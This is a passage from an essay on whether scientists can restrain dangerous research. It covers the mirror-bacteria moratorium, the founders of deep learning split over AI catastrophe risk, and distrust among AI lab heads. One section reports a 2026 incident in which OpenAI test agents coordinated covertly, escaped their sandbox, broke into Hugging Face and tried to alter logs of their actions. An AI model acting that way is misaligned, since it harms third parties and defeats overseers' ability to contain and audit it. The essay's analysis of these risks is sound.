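Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse to support work aimed at making them, and governments to prevent two decisive steps, making a complete mirror genome and making a complete set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on research into mirror molecules for medicine. Their recommendation is stricter than the 1974 moratorium, which was meant to be temporary.

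The signatories worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). They included the genome pioneer Craig Venter and the Nobel laureates Greg Winter and Jack Szostak (The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*). Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of them, and Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself (Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Most of the group were sceptical about the danger at first. People who argue against their own research programme are more credible than outsiders, but these scientists were giving up something that was at least a decade away.

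### Who disagreed

The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who is trying to build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. His *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (*Nature*, 2025) called for bridging the opposing views. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he says mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he and others consider it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research with possible medical benefits. But he has also warned that some mirror molecules could be toxic or become pollutants (Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*). Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, also warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash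 the Mirror Zombies*.

Much of the disagreement is about the steps that lead to a mirror organism. A mirror ribosome could produce useful proteins in a test tube, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. How much anyone needs it depends on what chemists can do without it. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, which followed an expert roundtable in January 2025, notes that chemical synthesis cannot yet produce some promising mirror molecules at scale. The WHO expects that better synthesis could meet medical needs. If the WHO is right, scientists would lose little by giving up the ribosome.

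The danger is also less certain than the appeal's strongest passages suggest. Ireland points out that some of the sugars that immune systems use to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. The biosecurity researcher Paul-Enguerrand Fady wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror microbes. These tests can use mirror molecules, without building an organism.

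### What happened after the appeal

Meetings followed quickly. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless later research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris that June, and The Debrief reported a consensus that self-regulation would not be enough. Scientists met again in Manchester and at the US National Academies in September 2025 (*Mirror Life* (2025)), and in Singapore a year later.

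The co-authors have organised further discussions through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund also provides the secretariat for a policy group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute on international affairs.

Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy in November 2025, have said they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life. Britain's main public research funder did not go as far, but it added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to set red lines, according to the United Nations University. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

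The American policy of July 2026 bars anyone using federal money from creating mirror organisms. It does not restrict most purely computational work, including the design of new organisms. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, no binding global prohibition exists yet, many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded research, and scientists have not agreed on the point at which research toward mirror life should stop.

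Some scientists have stopped working towards a mirror bacterium, though they could have continued. Ireland reports that the co-authors know of nobody still pursuing the goal. None of this yet shows that scientists can resist making a mirror bacterium, because nobody is able to make one.

Authority looks strong for now. Acquaintance is only moderate, since the signatories worked on the analysis together but are spread over nine countries and many specialties. More people will probably become able to make a mirror bacterium, because the work depends on two fields that the signatories want to continue, the chemistry of mirror molecules and the construction of ordinary synthetic cells. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a cell assembled from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has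 argued that an AI model more capable than today's could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

Detecting work on mirror bacteria depends on measures that are still mostly proposals, such as monitoring who buys the building blocks of mirror DNA. Making the bacteria would be long and expensive, so it would be harder to hide than a few weeks' work with a plasmid. Sanctions are untested where American funders have no influence. Scientists agree strongly about mirror bacteria but only weakly about mirror ribosomes, so they would be slow to punish a laboratory that built a mirror ribosome.

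### The cases side by side

The ratings in the table are judgements, and the two biological moratoria are treated as having held because no breach is known. Both held without full agreement on the danger, but researchers had to give up fairly little, and funders or governments were closely involved. None of the five cases shows personal ties alone restraining someone who could have gained a large immediate reward.

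| Case | Acquaintance | Visibility | Sanction | Authority | Agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | Fair | High | Weak | Weak, then a committee's | Weak, then stronger in wartime | Failed, then held |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fair | Partial | Little tested | Strong | Partial | Held |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | Strong among leaders | Fairly high | Mainly from governments | Strong | Weak | Held for a year |
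| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Strong, but protected the violator | High to confidants, low to others | Severe, but late | Unclear | Broad, without a clear rule | Failed |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Fair | Untested | Mainly from funders | Strong | Strong on the organism, weak on the steps | Not yet tested |

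## Deep learning's founders and their disagreement over catastrophic risk

Machine learning once had its own close circle, which formed around neural networks. These are programs made of many simple connected units, and they learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Today's large language models are deep networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

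Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Journalists call them the godfathers of AI. Hinton and Bengio now fear that the technology could cause a catastrophe, but LeCun does not.

### A small circle around an unfashionable method

For decades most AI researchers tried to make machines intelligent by giving them rules for handling symbols. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) describes neural networks as the challenger to this dominant programme. The networks had some early success, but critics objected that they oversimplified how brains learn, and according to *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) the approach lost popularity. Researchers could not train much larger networks effectively until the mid-2000s.

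Hinton, who settled in Toronto, kept working on neural networks throughout. LeCun spent a year with him as a postdoctoral researcher in the late 1980s, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to fund a programme under Hinton's direction. Its regular workshops gave Bengio, LeCun and a few other scattered researchers a meeting place, as Cold Spring Harbor had done for the phage researchers. Young researchers also moved between their laboratories. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato took his doctorate under LeCun and then joined Hinton's group, and Hugo Larochelle came to it from Bengio's.

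The deep learning circle dispersed after its work succeeded. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the next year Google bought their company and Hinton joined Google. LeCun went to Facebook, now Meta. In Mullins's model of how specialties grow, a group loses its community spirit at this stage. The circle was therefore closest when few people thought its work was dangerous. By the time Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks, its members had spent a decade at rival companies or in universities.

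The field also outgrew the interests that had held the group together. *Deep Learning in Science* cites an analysis of publications since the 1950s which suggests that neuroscience is no longer the main guide for AI research. The boundary of the field is also now in dispute. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) quotes a Toronto researcher's recollection that "AI" used to mean the rule-based approach. Once industry and government began to use the word for deep learning, Toronto received a lot of money for a new institute, and another university produced citation figures to show that it had more people doing AI. Both universities could be right, because the count depends on which approach it covers.

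### What each of them said in late 2026

On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke to members of Congress at a closed briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked afterwards how long they had to set up safeguards, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He argued that AI had begun to design better AI, that this would get out of control unless people did something, and that "we need to slow down". The same month he told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

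Hinton's warnings have changed since 2023. According to Fortune (2026), he first worried mainly about bad actors and loss of control, and by 2025 he also expected rich people to use AI to replace workers. His own forecasts are less dramatic than the one-year deadline might suggest. In mid-2026 he thought AI would match Albert Einstein within about twenty years, though perhaps not in the next few. In September he attributed to other researchers the prediction that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive in "only a few years".

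Bengio told an interviewer in November that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He had explained his reasoning at the World Economic Forum in January. He said companies were moving from tools to agents, systems that act in the world to achieve a goal. An agent might have the wrong goal or find a harmful shortcut to the right one. "We don't have the equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake," he said in an interview (Sharma, 2026, *Davos 2026*). Asked whether AI was already a weapon of mass destruction, Bengio said it was not but could become one, and he called for international rules with red lines like those for nuclear weapons.

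LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the recent incidents with AI agents on poor design and oversight. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said AI systems improve gradually and in several fields at once, so an all-powerful AI cannot appear suddenly. He also said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

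Andrew Ng helped launch Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, but was not one of the three prizewinners. According to Asianet Newsable, in September he called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and said the latest warnings had dismayed him. He accepts that AI brings real dangers, such as cyberattacks, and wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems" and better testing.

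These four positions differ on several questions, and a person could side with Hinton on one and with LeCun on another.

### Whether language models lead to something more capable

LeCun thinks that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they depend on the text they were trained on and do not understand the physical world well enough. He expects world models, systems that learn to predict what will happen around them, to eventually overtake language models. His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models. In Seoul he said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development.

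That exception covers much of what Hinton and Bengio are worried about. Both co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), which has 22 authors. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI progress so fast that years of advances take months or less. AI research is mostly digital work with clear measures of success, so companies may be able to automate it before most other jobs. Better AI would then act as a larger and more skilled research workforce, which would produce still better AI.

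The paper reports evidence that the automation has started. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues also list weaknesses, including that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

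Whether the loop would speed up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the automated workforce, and that the larger workforce works 30 per cent faster, but the next improvement of the same size takes 20 per cent more effort. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.3 ÷ 1.2, or about 8 per cent, with each doubling. If the next improvement took 40 per cent more effort, progress would slow by about 7 per cent each time. Economists summarise this balance in a number *r*, the returns to research effort, which in the usual model is

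*r* = log(1.3) ÷ log(1.2) ≈ 1.4

in the first case and about 0.8 in the second. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. (The percentages here are invented.)

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, within about a year and a half of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now if nothing else slowed it.

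The data are limited, and other obstacles may matter. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the available evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. Training a model can also take three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this kind of delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He concludes that growth that approaches infinity at a particular date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that the time each round of AI improvement takes is pivotal. Growth could still be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a particular date.

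LeCun could therefore be right about language models but wrong about the danger. If language models become good enough at software and mathematics to do most AI research, they might help invent the new kind of system he thinks is necessary. But writing code well is a different skill from judging which ideas are worth trying, and according to the paper, nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate. The evidence makes fast progress plausible enough to prepare for, but it doesn't show that Hinton is right.

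### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

The incident that alarmed many people in 2026 began when OpenAI tested about 1,200 agents on computer security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

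Hinton called this a "little Chernobyl". Chan and colleagues use it as an example of how AI systems might get around containment, and warn that more capable ones might keep running outside their developers' computers. LeCun told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He called the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to hold the agents, "leaky and horribly designed", and said such incidents are "totally preventable".

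The two explanations are compatible. Evidently the containment was poor and the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI wanted. But poor containment explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they tried to alter the records. LeCun could answer that an agent under pressure to complete a task may hide whatever would count against it, without wanting freedom. That is likely but not very reassuring, because Bengio also worries about systems that find a harmful shortcut to a goal somebody gave them.

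LeCun expects good engineering to keep working as agents improve, while Hinton and Bengio doubt it will. The 2026 incident can't settle this, because it happened in a badly built sandbox. A better test would be to have a sceptic inspect a sandbox and declare it sound before any agents run in it. Nobody could then blame a breakout on known leaks, and if the agents stayed inside, LeCun's case would be stronger, at least for agents of that ability.

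They also disagree about who would gain from new rules. Hinton and Bengio think the public needs them, but De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun worries less about extinction than about large companies shaping regulation to suit themselves. Ng called the warnings a "wave of PR". Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that LeCun has a commercial interest too, because he competes with the companies that build language models. The same column notes that he called Amodei honest as well as deluded, so he is not simply accusing the other side of lying.

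### What would make a dissenter accept a halt

In 1939 Enrico Fermi doubted that a chain reaction was likely, yet he agreed to hold back his results because two colleagues outvoted him. For LeCun or Ng to show similar restraint, they would need a group whose majority they accepted as binding. Fermi had one at Columbia, where the physicists concerned could meet in person and lost little by waiting. The founders of deep learning have no such group. Even a poll of everyone in the field would give LeCun no new information, since he already knows that many of his colleagues disagree with him.

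Cost matters as well. Let *q* be the probability a researcher gives to a catastrophe, *a* the chance that a halt would prevent it, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of halting. The researcher has reason to accept the halt when

*q* × *a* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose that *H* is 1,000, *a* is 0.1 and *C* is 1. Someone should then accept the halt if *q* is above 1 per cent. Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent is well above that threshold, but a sceptic who puts the danger at 0.1 per cent will refuse. If a narrower halt reduced *C* to 0.05, the threshold would fall to 0.05 per cent and the same sceptic would accept. These values are invented too, except for Hinton's estimate. A person who thinks catastrophe has no chance of happening will never accept on these grounds, however small *C* is.

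Such a person might still accept a halt because of smaller harms. LeCun thinks the sandboxes were badly designed and Ng wants better testing, so both should find it easy to support a rule against running agents with hacking skills in environments that aren't properly secured. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring isolated environments for certain tests, including networks with no outside connection. This resembles the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, which people who disputed the hazard followed partly because they had to give up so little.

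A narrow rule would do much less about what Hinton fears most, an AI system that designs its successors, because the system could do this inside a secure network. A general slowdown would require agreement that this process is itself dangerous. LeCun is unlikely to agree while he thinks the underlying systems are a dead end, and he has staked a company and years of public argument on that view.

Some researchers have changed their minds. Semafor reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to work on that risk. His case suggests that events can persuade a researcher, though he had taken the danger seriously for years and his views had to change less than LeCun's would.

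### Whether the founders still have authority

None of the deep learning founders is today in a position comparable to that of Fermi and Frédéric Joliot, who each had results of their own to withhold. Hinton is an emeritus professor, Bengio works at the Université de Montréal and the nonprofit LawZero, and LeCun has left Meta for a company that builds a different kind of model. A laboratory doesn't need permission from any of them to train a larger language model, and the training could continue even if all three agreed to stop.

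They could still have influence without formal power, as the star scientists in Azoulay and colleagues' study did. But LeCun's years at Meta give reason for doubt. He was its chief AI scientist for seven years, and the company kept training language models while he argued publicly that they were not the way to human-level intelligence. If he could not turn his own employer away from the approach, he probably could not restrain other companies. Hinton gave up whatever influence he had inside Google when he left. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports that he resigned so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

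The September paper offers some evidence that researchers at the laboratories respect the founders' judgement, since its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. But in June Clark had co-written an Anthropic report on AI systems building their successors, so he did not need Hinton or Bengio to convince him that the subject mattered. No author gives an affiliation with Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. Signing a paper with the founders is also a much smaller step than giving up a training run at their request.

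A founder's support may matter most to someone inside a laboratory who already has doubts. An engineer who raises a concern alone can seem timid or eccentric, and it must help to point out that Hinton shares it. An engineer who wants to carry on can cite LeCun or Ng in the same way. When the leading figures disagree, people on either side can find one who supports what they already meant to do.

### How far a divided elite can move opinion

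The founders may not need to agree fully if enough of them can persuade the public and its representatives. Hinton's prestige helped bring members of Congress to a briefing, and the only Republican who came, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, did not wait for the experts to agree. By SBS's account, he said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior independent species, lawmakers should take it seriously. More than 1,300 computer scientists had already signed a letter urging the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, describe the letter as a deliberate echo of Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

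The September paper is better suited to persuading doubters than a prediction of doom would be. Its authors repeatedly call the evidence preliminary or mixed, and they recommend preparing for an intelligence explosion without claiming that one will come. They want policymakers to require more information on how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer or constrain a rapid acceleration, and help society prepare to adapt to one. They also warn that governments could abuse the power to constrain AI research, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. A reader who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely could still accept the proposal for better information. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the paper as a working paper from two research centres, so for now its influence depends on its arguments and its signatories' reputations.

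Unlike the signatories of the 1974 letter, these authors do not promise to give anything up themselves. The scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly commit their employers, and the paper directs its proposals to governments. If governments adopt them, they will do so through regulation or treaties. These may well be more reliable than a promise among colleagues, but they would not show that personal ties can restrain researchers without a law.

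Politicians had responded little by September. Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington, and President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. Leading senators of both parties resumed talks on older proposals, but SBS attributes the renewed interest to the Hugging Face incident. When Kennedy asked the Senate to quickly pass a bill meant to keep agents under human control, Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it. Still, the concern crossed party lines. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump supporter, both spoke about AI going rogue at the same gathering in Washington.

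The founders' contribution to the effect of the incident is hard to isolate, just as the effect of Gregory Breit's efforts is hard to separate from that of the German victories of 1940. Disagreement among the founders probably reduced their contribution. Pogue, in *AI risks*, interviewed both Hinton and Ng for a television report in late September, and a viewer with no training in the subject had little basis for choosing between them. Officials who oppose a slowdown can cite a Turing Award winner too.

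A sceptic's account of an incident can still support stricter rules. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, agreed with LeCun that the Hugging Face break-in was preventable, and called it the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Someone who believes that has a good reason to make companies pay for the damage their agents cause, whether or not AI could escape human control.

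## Trust and distrust among the heads of the AI laboratories

Unlike the founders of deep learning, the heads of the frontier AI laboratories can call off a large training run. There are only a few of them, and several have known one another for ten years or more. Judged only by how well they know one another, they are better placed to agree on restraint than the physicists of 1939 were.

### Who knows whom

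| Head | Company in 2026 | Earlier ties to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Founded OpenAI with Musk, Sutskever and others in 2015 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Worked at Google, then at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020 |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Shane Legg in 2010 |
| Elon Musk | xAI | Invested in DeepMind; main funder of OpenAI until he left in 2018 |
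| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | Worked at Google, then was OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft AI | Left Google in 2022; Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Never a colleague of the others; competes for their staff |

Seven people form 21 pairs, and in seven of those pairs both people were at OpenAI together or at DeepMind together. Sutskever and Amodei also worked at Google after it bought DeepMind in 2014, which raises the number to 11 if it is counted. None of the 11 includes Zuckerberg. The density of the network depends on what counts as a tie, as Collins found with his laser builders.

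Some of the seven also met at conferences about the dangers of AI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, held a private meeting in Puerto Rico that Musk, Hassabis, Suleyman and Sutskever attended. Two years later the institute held another at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Musk and Hassabis sat on the same panel there. The participants endorsed a list of principles, one of which was that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

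Between the two conferences, Altman and Musk started OpenAI, partly because they did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, to be the first to build very powerful AI. Their reasons therefore included distrust of someone they knew.

People in a dense network do not necessarily trust one another. Density is the share of possible pairs who are in contact, while trust is how far one person in a pair expects the other to keep a promise when breaking it would be advantageous. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Sutskever, who were at OpenAI together, form six pairs, and at least three of these fell out openly. Amodei left because he no longer believed Altman, Sutskever tried to remove Altman, and Musk sued him and the company. Altman is in all three pairs, so the distrust may have more to do with one central figure than with the network as a whole.

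### How Amodei stopped believing Altman

Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, described the break between OpenAI and Anthropic's founders in The Atlantic in September 2026. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* (龙) and *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (量子位, 2026) retell his account. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin wrote an earlier account for The Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished.

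The people involved started as friends. In 2016 Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who knew Daniela from an earlier job, often visited. Brockman once argued that AI developers should tell every American what was coming, while Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be wiser to tell the government first. To Vima reports that Brockman concluded the two men did not want the public to know, and that years later he still thought the conversation showed a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

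In 2017 Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI, which needed money. An adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the AI companies, and eventually coordinate between them and the US government. Brockman saw this idea as a way to raise funds. Roose reports that Brockman and Sutskever proposed an auction in which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They reasoned that governments would eventually seize such a technology anyway. Brockman told Amodei that the buyers would be the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China.

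Amodei wrote to them in December 2017 that the plan would intensify an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country, and says it briefly discussed becoming an international project. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because governments that fund an international project could also get access to what it produces. The idea began as a way for rivals to cooperate, but it left Amodei thinking that his colleagues could not be trusted with the technology.

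Amodei's distrust of Altman grew out of smaller disputes. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him if he did a bad job. Later Amodei asked for the list of customers approved to test the language model GPT-3. He said afterwards that he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

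The dispute most relevant to restraint was about a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another organisation, and help it, if that organisation came closer to building AGI safely. Amodei wanted the contract for Microsoft's $1 billion investment to say that Microsoft could not block this. The contract did not say this, and Amodei believed Altman had misled him about the negotiations. In 龙's retelling, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused, but in 量子位's, he let Amodei think that he had taken care of it. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

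Altman had grievances too. He once called the Amodeis into a room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and he named another executive as his source. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings shouted at him. Other colleagues told Roose that Dario Amodei would cut arguments short by declaring his choice the morally right one, which made anyone who disagreed seem indifferent to safety. Some managers suspected that Dario was using safety to gain power. He also cared about getting credit, and was angry when nobody told him that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama.

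By 2020 Amodei's allies had private Slack channels and their own vocabulary, and Amodei had begun to write down the occasions on which he thought Altman had misled him. Burt's argument about echo applies to such a group, because friends who already suspect someone tend to pass on stories that fit their suspicions. The suspicions may still be true, but agreement among seven close colleagues is weaker evidence than seven separate judgements would be.

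Before leaving, Amodei asked for his safety team to have the right to stop new product releases. He was refused, as he had expected. The Journal instead emphasises that he insisted on reporting directly to the board and would not work with Brockman. Both accounts could be true, and together they suggest the quarrel was about power as well as safety.

The group hired lawyers to negotiate what they called "the Divorce". They won a few weeks to recruit OpenAI's staff, and in return promised not to recruit any more of them for the next year. They could take some research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public. In December 2020 Amodei told an online meeting of the whole company that he and six others were resigning. Minutes later OpenAI removed all seven from the call, closed their accounts and locked their laptops remotely.

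### The attempt to remove Altman in 2023

Sutskever turned against Altman as well. In 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he told other members that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. The New Yorker's profile of Altman, discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, confirms that Sutskever gathered seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman. The board fired Altman that November. People on a call afterwards remember him answering a question about a pattern of deception with "I can't change my personality", though he does not recall saying it.

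Here colleagues who had seen Altman's conduct at close range removed him, a far more severe sanction than gossip. He returned within days, after about 700 OpenAI employees, most of the company, threatened to resign. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. The sanction failed either because the charges were weaker than Sutskever thought or because Altman was too valuable to the staff and investors for the charges to matter. Sutskever left the company in May 2024.

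### How a history of distrust changes the evidence

People who have worked together notice things about each other that strangers would miss, but their history also affects how they interpret what they notice. Suppose two companies have agreed to pause large training runs, and one learns that the other has rented an enormous data centre. To use invented figures, suppose a company breaking the agreement is three times as likely to do this as one keeping it. If the first company's head had put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent, the news should raise that estimate to about 14 per cent. If the head had started at 40 per cent, it should rise to 67 per cent. The more trusting head would ask for an explanation, while the more suspicious one might well resume training.

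Something similar happened in February 2026, when talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed on a Friday afternoon after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within hours Altman announced a deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon. OpenAI said it had negotiated its own safeguards, and Altman later wrote that he had been trying to calm the situation but that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and reflected "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". Someone without Amodei's history at OpenAI might have accepted Altman's explanation, or at least waited to hear it. Amodei may have judged Altman correctly, but he relied on his memory of OpenAI and did so before Altman had explained himself.

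When one company holds back a product, news of that product can still prompt a rival to hurry. By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. According to a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, OpenAI had considered releasing its own assistant in March 2023, but rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached it in mid-November 2022. Altman told his staff to get an assistant ready as quickly as possible, and they released ChatGPT two weeks later.

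The report relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI would presumably have released a chatbot within months anyway. Still, the news about Anthropic reached OpenAI and had the opposite effect from what the condition of visibility assumes. OpenAI knew that Claude existed but had no reason to believe that Anthropic would keep holding it back.

### What acquaintance is still good for

The heads of the laboratories can at least reach one another. In 1939 the French physicists did not answer Leo Szilard's letter. Late in 2020, when relations were already very bad, Altman could still go to Amodei's house and ask him to stay at OpenAI. Three years later the company's directors, having just fired Altman, quickly reached Amodei by telephone to discuss merging with Anthropic under his leadership, though they soon dropped the idea. When Amodei called in September 2026 for AI to advance more slowly, Altman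 and Musk backed him almost at once.

Former colleagues also know what the other side will accept. The terms of the 2020 split show that people who distrusted each other could still reach a written agreement, drafted by lawyers and limited to a few specific matters. The limit on recruiting lasted only a year. The promise not to disparage each other required goodwill, and it did not end the hostility. Amodei has described OpenAI as "evil" in internal messages, and in February 2026 Altman publicly called Anthropic's advertisements "deceptive". At a summit in New Delhi the same month, India's prime minister asked the technology leaders on stage to join hands for a photograph, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, would only touch elbows.

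The photograph is weak evidence about restraint, because people who dislike each other can keep a contract. Dislike matters more when an agreement is vague and each side has to give the other the benefit of the doubt.

### Why the heads can do little to punish each other

In the earlier model, peers punish a breach by withdrawing, but a contact who has already withdrawn cannot do so again. Altman and Amodei have already lost each other's good opinion, so neither can punish the other this way. Of the six other heads in the table, three have already broken with Altman, so at most three can still punish him by withdrawing. Those three run competing companies, except for Suleyman, who works for an investor in OpenAI.

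The possible gain is also large. Murgia reports in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that may exceed $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a new model that raised a company's value by 1 per cent would be worth $10 billion to its shareholders. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, so he would mostly gain influence.

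But money may not be the main obstacle. The podcaster Raj Shamani asked Altman why Amodei, Sutskever, Musk and OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati had gone their own ways. Infobae reports that Altman, without naming anyone, said many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology because so much is at stake. In his account, they think another person's approach is bad, so they cannot let that person accumulate power. Altman has an interest in describing his critics this way, because it makes their complaints about his honesty sound like a common state of mind. He also said the world is much better off with several competing laboratories than with one that has too much power.

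But Murgia independently reaches much the same conclusion about both companies. A former Anthropic researcher told her that one motive was "fear that the next guy will do it even worse". Someone who believes this will weigh the harm that a less careful rival might do if a halt gave it the lead. Distrust therefore makes carrying on look like the responsible choice, even to a person who takes the danger seriously.

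Amodei seems to reason this way about himself. He used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb, and he has compared himself to Szilard. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) links the comparison to Szilard's decision that America had to build the bomb before Nazi Germany did, and adds that Amodei's reckless rival could be China or Altman. Szilard also tried to persuade his competitors to keep quiet, which is a more useful model for restraint, but he failed with the one whose answer mattered most.

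### Whether the staff form a better network

Employees and customers could punish Altman for the Pentagon deal because he depended on them. Other laboratory heads had little to do with it. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*, a New York Times report, describes OpenAI employees asking executives whether they had given in to the government. At least one employee left for Anthropic, whose app became the most downloaded in Apple's store.

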